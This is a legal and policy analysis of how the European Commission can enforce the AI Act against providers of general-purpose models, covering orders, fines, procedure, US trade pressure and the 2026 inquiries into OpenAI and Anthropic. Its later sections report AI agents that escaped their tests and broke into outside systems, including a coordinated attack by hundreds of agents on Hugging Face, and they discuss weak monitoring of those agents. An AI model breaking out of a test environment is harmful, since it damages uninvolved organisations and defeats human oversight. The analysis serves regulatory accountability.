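Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request changes when the AI Office finds that a provider's work falls short, even if the provider disagrees. These requests are in practice orders, because Article 101 lets the Commission impose fines, including on providers that ignore a request.

### From dialogue to recall

The conditions below come from the European Commission's *Article 93* and *Article 101*, which reproduce the Act as it stood after the Omnibus of July 2026.

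| Step | Legal condition |
|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | None. The Office may hold one before the Commission requests a measure |
| Binding commitments | During the dialogue, the provider offers measures to reduce a systemic risk at Union level |
| Order to comply with the Act | Necessary and appropriate, and concerns the duties in Articles 53 and 54 |
| Order to reduce a risk | Necessary and appropriate, after a Commission evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at Union level |
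| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Necessary and appropriate |
| Fine | The provider intentionally or negligently broke the relevant rules, mishandled a request for information, refused access to a model or ignored an order |

Commitments can suit both the provider and the Commission. In the invented cyber example, the provider might offer to suspend any account after three suspicious requests. The Commission could make the offer binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by changing its behaviour, without a formal finding that it broke the law.

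The consequences are less clear if the provider breaks its commitment. The European Commission can reopen a closed case under its implementing regulation on proceedings. But Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93 and does not list a broken commitment as a ground. A provider could argue that it had volunteered the measure, and the Commission would then have to prove the original infringement.

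Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that restricting a model could make certain versions or functions unavailable in the EU. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal stops further supply, while recall also aims to disable copies customers already have. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September 2026 that the Commission could take these steps "in extreme cases and where necessary".

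Article 93 applies only to providers, so the Commission can use it to order a developer to stop offering a model's published weights, but not to act against a European company that runs a downloaded copy. This gap affects some of the most capable models. In July 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot presented Kimi K3, which was billed as the world's largest open-weight model, according to The Next Web.

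Before the Commission orders a measure, it must normally hear the provider. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that this right comes from an older EU regulation on product safety checks. Under *Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), the authority must state its exact grounds, explain how the company can challenge the measure, and give it at least ten working days to respond. An order could therefore follow about two weeks after the Commission proposes it. If the matter is too urgent to wait, the authority can skip the hearing.

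### A poor risk model without a proven danger

Suppose the provider in the cyber example used the lowest of its analysts' five estimates, left out attacks on hospitals and cannot justify how much it says its safeguards reduce the risk. The Office then has a strong case that the provider breached its duty under Article 55 to assess systemic risks properly, even though nobody has shown that the model itself is dangerous.

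On a literal reading of Article 93, the Commission could not order a provider to redo its risk assessment under Article 55. The article allows orders to comply only with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU. The Commission could order the provider to complete its documentation, which for models with systemic risk must include a description of the tests and their results. Christoph's summary, that the Commission can order a provider to "comply with its obligations", is broader than the text.

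The Commission also cannot yet order a provider to reduce a risk. However damaging the documents are, it must first evaluate the model and find cause for serious concern. It can then demand "mitigation measures". A stronger filter clearly qualifies, but a better-sourced estimate of the number of criminal groups may not.

Article 93 sets the fewest written conditions for the most drastic measures. Read literally, it makes it easier for the Commission to take a model off the market than to order a better filter. A court would probably not accept that result, because EU measures must be proportionate. Withdrawing a model because of one badly sourced estimate would be hard to defend. The Commission could more easily defend a narrower restriction, such as keeping a new version that can control customers' computers off the EU market until the provider has assessed that use.

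The Commission could also rely on recital 164 in the Act's preamble. It states that "compliance with the obligations should be enforceable" through requests for appropriate measures, with no exception for Article 55 (Springlex, 2024). This suggests that the drafters did not intend the gap. But a recital can only help interpret an article, not add a power the article leaves out. The Omnibus amended other parts of the Act but left Article 93 unchanged.

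The Commission could still fine this provider, because Article 101 covers any intentional or negligent infringement of "the relevant provisions of this Regulation", which is broad enough to include Article 55. The Commission does not have to test the model or prove that it is dangerous. It can fine a provider for a poor risk assessment even though it has no clear power to order a better one. The threat of a fine may be enough to make the provider improve its assessment, because a longer infringement can mean a larger fine. But imposing a fine takes much longer than giving an order.

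The Commission may find it easier to fine a provider for misleading answers than for poor methods. If it formally requests all five estimates and the provider sends only the lowest, it can fine the provider without proving which estimate was right. It is less certain that this ground for fines covers errors in a Model Report the provider sent under the Code, because the provision begins by referring to formal requests. The Office could avoid the problem by requesting the report again under Article 91.

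### Interim measures

Another possible route under the implementing regulation is for the Commission to order interim measures before opening proceedings. It may do so if the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage, for instance to health or safety. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. The measures can include keeping a model off the market.

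This power could cover a breach of Article 55, since the regulation does not limit it to particular articles of the Act, but the urgency condition would exclude most cases of poor paperwork. In the cyber example, the Commission would need evidence that serious damage might occur before it could finish an ordinary investigation.

The power also has a legal weakness. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 mentions interim measures, and Article 101 authorises the Commission only to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may lead to a fine. A provider could argue that the Commission has given itself a power the legislators did not grant. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, and that the regulation only sets out how to do so quickly. The Commission would be safer relying on both provisions in the same decision.

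### The maximum fine

The maximum is 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

maximum fine = the larger of (0.03 × turnover) and €15 million.

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, so the fixed sum matters only to companies below that size.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
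| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

Christoph puts the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. The percentage is lower than the 6% allowed under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and the 4% allowed under the General Data Protection Regulation.

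The maximum fine depends on the company's turnover, not on how dangerous its model is. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million faces at most €15 million, even if its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Using the previous year's turnover also favours fast-growing companies. If turnover triples from €10 billion to €30 billion, the maximum in the second year is €300 million, only 1% of that year's turnover.

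For a large company, the maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days' turnover. Whether that deters the company depends on how much it would gain by breaking the rules. Suppose a company with a turnover of €20 billion could earn an extra €200 million in profit by skipping a month of testing. If it expects the maximum fine of €600 million, skipping the tests is profitable only if the chance of a fine is below one in three. If it expects a fine of €150 million, it would gain €50 million even if the fine were certain. These figures leave out damage to the company's reputation and the risk that the Commission restricts the model.

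### How the Commission sets the amount

When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. A provider that left one minor scenario out of its report for a month should pay far less than one that released several models without assessing their risks. Article 101 also requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", so the Commission could justify a larger fine if the provider would still profit from the infringement after paying a small one.

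The Commission must also take into account any binding commitments the provider made under Article 93 and any commitments it made in a code of practice. The Act does not specify how much credit a signatory gets. A company that followed the Code closely and made an honest mistake could reasonably expect a smaller fine. A company that signed the Code and then ignored it has a weaker claim, and its signature is evidence that it knew what good practice required.

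Meta and other companies that did not sign the code of practice face the same maximum fine as those that did. They can still show that their own methods were careful, but they cannot cite commitments under the code as a reason for a lower fine.

The Commission can fine a provider that ignores an order, but it probably cannot charge the provider for each day it fails to comply. Article 101 mentions such "periodic penalty payments" only in the sentence on how to calculate amounts, and no provision in the article gives the Commission the power to impose them.

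### The steps of a fining procedure

The implementing regulation lets the Commission investigate, request documents and order measures before it opens formal proceedings. The proceedings then run as follows:

1. The Commission opens proceedings.
2. If it believes that it can prove an infringement, it sends the provider its preliminary findings.
3. The provider can then ask for access to the file, which it cannot see before this point.
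4. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing.
5. The Commission imposes a fine or closes the case.

The provider receives every document mentioned in the findings, with confidential passages removed. It has no right to see the internal documents of the Commission or the Scientific Panel. If the Panel's experts disagreed privately about whether the provider's risk model was adequate, the provider might never find out, even though this could help its defence.

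The provider's reply can be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes that serve only as evidence. That leaves room to defend a risk model in detail and attach the spreadsheets, but three weeks is too short to run a new uplift study. The provider can ask for more time, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The regulation does not mention an oral hearing.

The Commission can reopen a closed case if, for example, the provider supplied misleading information or the model's systemic risks have changed significantly. A provider that gives its model powerful new tools a year after its case closes could therefore have the case reopened.

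The Commission has five years to impose a fine, but for a continuing infringement that period starts only when the infringement ends. A provider that never repairs a defective risk assessment may therefore remain at risk of a fine as long as the model is on the market. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it, and steps to enforce payment restart that period.

The provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has unlimited jurisdiction over the amount. The Court can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The theoretical risk of a higher fine discourages weak appeals.

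### What a provider could lose in Europe

The possible loss of the EU market may give the Commission more leverage than the fine does. Suppose a provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion earns a fifth of it in the EU. Losing that market would cost it €4 billion in sales every year, while the fine would be a single payment of at most €600 million. A two-month restriction would cost it about €670 million in sales.

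The threat is much weaker for a provider that earns little in Europe. If the EU accounts for less than 3% of its turnover, the maximum fine is more than a year of its EU sales. Such a provider might prefer to leave the EU market, although it would still owe any fine for past infringements. The Commission could also struggle to collect the money from a company with no assets in the Union.

A provider can also stay in the European market but release a new model there months later than elsewhere, or offer Europeans a version with fewer functions. If it uses the delay to finish its risk assessment, the rules have worked as intended. But delays put political pressure on the Commission, because European companies have to compete with rivals that already have the better model.

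A model kept out of the EU can also still cause harm there. In the cyber example, criminals could use a model available only in the United States to attack European companies. The AI Office would have lost much of its power over the provider, because the Act's duties apply to models on the EU market.

### American pressure

The US government has threatened to retaliate against EU fines on American technology companies. *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 21 July 2026) reported that members of Congress wanted an investigation of the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act under Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which lets the president impose tariffs on countries that discriminate against American companies.

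Three days later, after the Commission's €890 million fine on Google, Trump said the United States would open such an investigation, according to CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026). He threatened tariffs unless the EU reversed its penalties, according to *Europe Has Been Cashing in on American Tech* (2026), from the conservative website RedState. RedState also described a lobbying campaign for US agencies to review their contracts with European companies, so retaliation could hurt businesses that have nothing to do with AI.

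The investigation had apparently still not begun four months later. In late November, the Townhall opinion article *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) urged Trump to open it formally. The United States was preparing new tariffs on the EU and 15 other economies at the time, but these followed a separate investigation into excess industrial capacity, according to LBC's *Donald Trump readying to impose fresh tariffs on US' biggest trading partners*.

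These threats concern older laws, and no one has yet been fined under the AI Act. But the complaint is that Europe takes money from American companies, and it would apply equally to a fine on OpenAI or Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, and noted that these could escalate tensions with the United States.

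The Commission fined Google despite growing American criticism, so such pressure doesn't always prevent fines. It may still affect which power the Commission chooses. Binding commitments appeal to both sides because they avoid headlines about a fine and the provider does not have to admit an infringement. But the Commission might accept weak commitments to avoid a trade dispute, and outsiders might not find out, because Article 93 does not require it to publish them.

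### An unsettled standard

The Commission would also have to defend its decision in court, which could be difficult because "state of the art" is vague. The Code names no risk modelling method that meets this standard, so a provider could call respected researchers to testify that its method was reasonable, and argue that choosing one side of an open scientific debate was not negligent.

To impose a fine, the Commission must show that the provider broke the Act. Breaching the Code is not enough, because the Code is voluntary. If the provider signed the Code, the Commission could argue that the provider abandoned its chosen method of demonstrating compliance without adequately replacing it.

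Some cases would avoid most of this difficulty. A provider that never assessed the risk of cyberattacks, or hid test results the Commission had asked for, cannot blame an unclear standard. A provider that described a risk as "moderate" where SaferAI would have given a probability has a much better defence. If the Commission began with such a case and lost, other providers would have less reason to take its criticism seriously, but if it won, the judgment would give everyone a clearer standard than the Code does.

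### Early or cautious enforcement

In July 2026, shortly before the Commission's powers took effect, think tanks, members of the European Parliament and dozens of AI experts published an open letter on how it should use them. According to The Next Web, they urged it to act as soon as concerns arise. According to Soares, they also called on it to use the powers "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the credibility of the whole regime depends on penalties in appropriate cases.

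SaferAI was among the organisations behind the letter. Its policy lead, Chloé Touzet, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". She wanted the Office to focus its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models. She thought it could begin with cyber risks, but should not ignore biological risks or loss of control just because no visible incident had occurred. SaferAI works for the Office as a contractor and develops risk models, so it could benefit from stricter enforcement. Its argument is still sound for rare and severe harms, because the first visible incident may be a disaster.

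The European Commission has preferred to start with cooperation. Its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says that the Office has held technical dialogues with providers since 2025 to improve how they assess and reduce risks. The Office planned to continue these dialogues after August 2026 and, "if anything, intensify" them.

There are good reasons for this approach. Risk modelling for AI is new, and an engineer may discuss a doubtful assumption more openly if the conversation is unlikely to end in a fine. Providers can also share results before a model's release, when the Commission's power to demand them is uncertain. The Office is also short of staff. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for its new enforcement tasks, but Soares reports that these depend on the EU's 2027 budget. A long court case could occupy many of the people who would otherwise review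 new models.

Cooperation works only if providers believe that the Commission will use its powers when talks fail. The dialogues are private, so outsiders cannot judge whether they have led to better risk models. Christoph warns that if the first structured dialogues end in vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office wants to avoid confrontation. Other EU bodies, including the European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, have also called for firm enforcement, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor.

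The early history of the Digital Services Act suggests a middle course. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but he says platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. The AI Office could take a similar course by setting deadlines in its dialogues, asking for binding commitments, and opening proceedings when a provider fails to meet them.

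By early December 2026, four months into Touzet's three-to-six-month period, the Commission had not announced any order, binding commitment or fine for a provider of a general-purpose model. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that in the case of OpenAI and Anthropic it had "only sent requests for information".

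## The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic over the 2026 test incidents

The Commission's first inquiry into specific events concerns harm that models did during testing. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three organisations. Neither company had meant its models to reach real targets.

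### From private briefings to reported proceedings

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). Anthropic made its own disclosure on 30 July. The next day, Commission officials said that both companies had informed them privately before going public, according to The Indian Express. One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally. The Commission could not yet demand answers because its power to do so began on 2 August. Soares quoted a group representing small technology companies that described Europe's response as "silence".

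After the general requests in August, the Commission became more critical in public. In early September it urged AI developers to take incident reporting seriously, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. By 18 September its spokesperson had confirmed that OpenAI had not formally reported a May incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in mid-October that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's account of the article, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged these insufficient and sent formal requests.

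The date of the Commission's specific questions about the incidents is uncertain. According to ECO, Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that the Commission had sent them the previous Friday, 6 November. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reports that the Commission approached the companies in October. Virkkunen's date is safer because she spoke on the record three days later, although there may also have been an earlier approach. KultureGeek reports that each company received two requests, which is consistent with one in August and one in November, and that the Commission received the replies on 24 November.

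On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, though the decision could slip to January. Neither company immediately commented. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Opening proceedings is the first formal step towards a possible fine, but it would not mean that either company had broken the law.

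### What the Commission asked

Uuk summarises the questions from an article by the news outlet Rapporteur, which quoted a Commission spokesperson. Each of them could help a reviewer check a different part of a provider's risk model:

| What the Commission asked | What the answer could help to estimate |
|---|---|
| How many incidents happened | How often a model under test reaches outside systems |
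| Where they affected the EU | How much harm reaches the Union |
| How the company changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices | Which scenarios and safeguards were missing before |
| Whether new models are harder to monitor | How likely staff are to notice a problem in time |

According to ECO, the Commission also wanted to know which models had behaved in this way.

The number of incidents can show that a provider underestimated how often they occur. If a provider had assumed one such incident every ten years, the chance of three or more in a single year would be about one in 6,500, assuming incidents were independent. News reports link OpenAI alone to three in 2026: RubyGems, Hugging Face and a German-language website that its agents used as a message board. The incidents may have had common causes, which would make three in a year less surprising, but a provider with that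 estimate would still have to revise it.

The question about monitoring could matter just as much. If staff stop 80% of escapes before any damage, the other 20% cause harm. If a new model is harder to monitor and staff stop only half, two and a half times as many escapes cause harm, even if the model is no better at hacking.

The companies' changes to their risk models since July are evidence of what they had considered before. If a provider added a scenario in August in which a model attacks an outside company during a test, its earlier list probably did not include one. The provider's lawyers therefore have a reason to describe the changes vaguely. The Office could encourage fuller answers by treating improvements to a risk model like incident reports, which the Code does not count as admissions of wrongdoing.

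### Harm during testing as part of a risk model

Risk models for cyber offence usually begin with an attacker who gets access to a released model, as the invented cyber example and SaferAI's nine scenarios do. In the summer's incidents, the provider supplied the model, the computing power and the hacking task, and there was no outside attacker.

Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI had also tested the models without the safeguards it uses in its commercial products, to see how far they could go. Providers cannot avoid this entirely, because the Code requires tests that draw out a model's full abilities. But a provider therefore cannot use the refusal rate of its released product to estimate the risk from its own tests.

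A simple risk model for testing would multiply three quantities:

harmful escapes per year = test runs × chance that a run reaches an outside system × chance that nobody stops it in time.

Suppose a provider does 50,000 test runs a year, one in 10,000 reaches an outside system, and staff stop 80% of those before they do damage. That gives an expected 50,000 × 0.0001 × 0.2, or one harmful escape a year. In the invented cyber example, releasing the model adds 1.4 successful attacks a year, so a provider that left testing out of its risk estimate would miss a large part of the total. If staff stop only 20% of escapes, the expected number of harmful escapes rises to four a year.

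OpenAI's account is evidence about that last factor. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. After another alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI has acknowledged that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A risk model that assumed staff would halt a test at the first warning sign would have underestimated the risk.

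The formula also treats every run alike, but ECO reports that more than 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. When agents cooperate, the average number of runs that escape can stay the same, but those runs escape together, so incidents are rarer and each can do far more damage. A provider that estimated severity from one agent working alone would underestimate it.

Nobody outside the companies and the Commission knows whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's risk models included harm during testing, because their Model Reports are confidential. The incidents do not prove that the assessments were poor, since a provider could have described this scenario, given good reasons for thinking it unlikely, and been unlucky. To judge whether that happened, the Office needs the estimates the companies made before July and the evidence they had at the time, including any earlier escapes. An estimate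 that OpenAI left unchanged after late May would be harder to defend than one it made in April.

### The argument that testing is exempt

The Commission may never judge those estimates if Article 2's exemption for pre-release research, testing and development covers the tests.

Zhang Ying sets out the case for a broad exemption in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). The Act's definitions of a general-purpose model and of a provider both depend on placing the model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. On this reading, a model that a company is only testing does not legally count as a general-purpose model, and the company is not yet its provider, so Article 55 does not apply. Zhang regards this as a flaw in the law.

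The Hugging Face case partly fits this argument. OpenAI said the model mainly responsible was an internal research model that it never released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

Some of the people who wrote the AI Act share this concern. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, and three other members warned that the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase" (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who also worked on the Act, told MLex (2026) that the law would need updating if the exemption turned out to be that broad. He argued that the risk begins with "technological availability", before any public release.

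Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is more cautious. He says in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models in testing. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around when a product enters the market. It therefore fits awkwardly with a model that interacted with real companies without being put on the market.

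### The argument that the Act applies

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test becomes a real-world test once it reaches Hugging Face's servers, but the phrase more naturally describes a trial planned to take place outside the laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic planned to keep their tests inside it. MLex calls the effect of an escape on the exemption unclear, and the exception looks like a weak basis for a fine.

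Article 55 offers better support, because it expressly includes risks from a model's *development*. If the Act did not apply before release, that word would seem to have no purpose. A company could answer that the duty begins at release but covers earlier work, so a provider that sells a model must then account for how it developed it. That reading gives effect to both articles, but it leaves the public unprotected while tests are running and never covers a model that stays in-house.

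The Code of Practice, which both companies signed, is clearer because its safety duties cover a model's whole life. But a voluntary code cannot remove an exemption from the Act, so the Commission would still need to rely on Article 55.

Uuk argues from the law's purpose, telling MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. EU courts do often interpret exceptions narrowly, especially in laws that protect safety. But they also expect penalties to have a clear legal basis, which would favour the companies.

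### Different answers from the Commission

The Commission rejects the claim that testing is out of its reach, but its explanations have varied:

| Position | Source | When the duty to assess risks would begin |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, depending on the case | MLex, 7 September | With internal use of a kind the Commission has yet to define |
| Duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement" | Soares, 21 September | Before testing |
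| The Commission can enforce the rules from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market | The New Indian Express, 6 October | Unclear, possibly only after the escape |
| The incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research | Bloomberg, 4 December, citing unnamed people | Before the harm |

Regnier, the Commission spokesman, gave the October explanation. The official quoted by Punto Informatico went further, saying that the Act becomes applicable only after such an escape. This reading works for incident reports, because a company can report an escape after it happens, but it works badly for risk models. If the duties begin only with the escape, the provider had no duty to assess that risk beforehand, and the Commission could not fault it for failing to do so.

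The position based on the whole life cycle avoids this problem and is closest to the wording of Article 55, but it does not clearly cover a model that never reaches the market. To cover such a model, the Commission would probably have to show that OpenAI's internal use of it counted as market placement. Lagodinsky said that deciding this case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". He has a point, because a company deciding how carefully to assess a test cannot wait months for the Commission to classify it.

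### Routes that avoid much of the dispute

OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face with another model, and Metz and Stone describe only that other model as unreleased. If Sol was already on the EU market, the exemption for work before release no longer covered it. The Commission could then ask whether OpenAI's risk assessment for Sol considered what it might do in tests alongside a stronger model. OpenAI could reply that the stronger model carried out most of the attack. It is also necessary to check whether each Claude model in Anthropic's incidents was already on the EU market, since a model on sale would be in a different legal position from a research version.

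The Commission can also examine what the companies did after the incidents. Under the Code, a provider may have to update a released model's Model Report after an incident involving a similar model. The Office could ask for the updated reports and check whether they cover harm during testing, without first deciding whether the Act applied to the unreleased model. Harshvardhan Pandit of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin made a similar suggestion to Soares, proposing to examine whether the companies keep their commitments under the Code, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents.

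This route would also help with timing. The incidents made public in July happened before the Commission could impose fines, so a company could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from that period. That defence would be much weaker if the company's risk assessment was still inadequate in the autumn.

The companies could also dispute whether the incidents affected the EU. The Act concerns systemic risks at Union level, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face are all American. The official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the Hugging Face attack had affected the EU market. The German-language website may give the Commission a clearer link to Europe, though the harm there seems to have been smaller.

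Even if the Commission won, it would still have to decide what to order. Article 93 lets it restrict models on the European market, so Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, was wrong to tell MLex that the Office cannot. But taking a model off the EU market would not stop its developer from testing it in California. Pandit notes that a company can also say it has shut the model down and moved on to another. He suggests that regulators consider restricting models' access to the internet until the company has fixed the problem. This would address the danger more directly, although the Commission would first have to evaluate the model and find cause for serious concern.

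Legislators could settle the matter by explicitly naming development in the law. Zhang points to Illinois, whose AI safety law lists development among the activities that bring a company under its rules. In both Illinois and California, however, the main disclosure duties begin when a company deploys a model, and the laws regulate earlier stages indirectly, through assessments of internal use and yearly outside audits.

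### What the AI Office knew and when

The Office learned of the incidents in very different ways:

| Incident | How it became public | What the Office received |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models and Hugging Face | Announcements by Hugging Face on 16 July and OpenAI on 21 July | A private briefing before OpenAI's announcement, and an incident report |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | Anthropic's announcement on 30 July | A private briefing before the announcement |
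| OpenAI's agents and RubyGems, in May | An account by independent security researchers on 11 September | No formal report by 18 September |
| OpenAI's agents and a German-language website | News reports around the start of September | A report, according to The Next Web; none, according to Euractiv |

Both accounts of the German website may have been correct at different times. The Next Web attributes the news of the report to the Commission, while Euractiv links to its own story from early September, so OpenAI may have filed the report in between.

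When asked in Lisbon, Virkkunen said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents, but that the Commission had no overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She did not say which cases, but the RubyGems incident fits that description, since outside researchers revealed it four months after it happened.

It is unclear whether OpenAI broke the law by not reporting the RubyGems incident. Soares writes that the AI Act required a report, but the duty covers only serious incidents, and Euractiv notes that the threshold is not entirely clear. The researchers said that OpenAI's agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim. If OpenAI is right, the incident may not have been serious enough to require a report.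 The company decides first whether an incident is serious, so the Office may never hear about those the company considers minor.

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that similar future incidents may fall outside the duty. Providers do not have to report near misses separately, so the Office can miss warning signs like those of late May. OpenAI could watch its models reach the internet for weeks before the attack without having to tell the Office.

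Another obstacle, according to Virkkunen, is that the companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. A provider with poor monitoring therefore reports less and may look safer to the Office than a competitor that finds and reports every escape.

The problem also extends beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. Soares reports that Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a test. According to Punto Informatico, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel in October about incidents at Meta and at independent evaluation organisations. The Commission has confirmed sending specific questions about incidents only to OpenAI and Anthropic. If it asked every provider of an advanced model how many test runs it had carried out and how many had reached an outside system, including those that did no damage, it could compare the rates and identify providers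 whose estimates were unusual.
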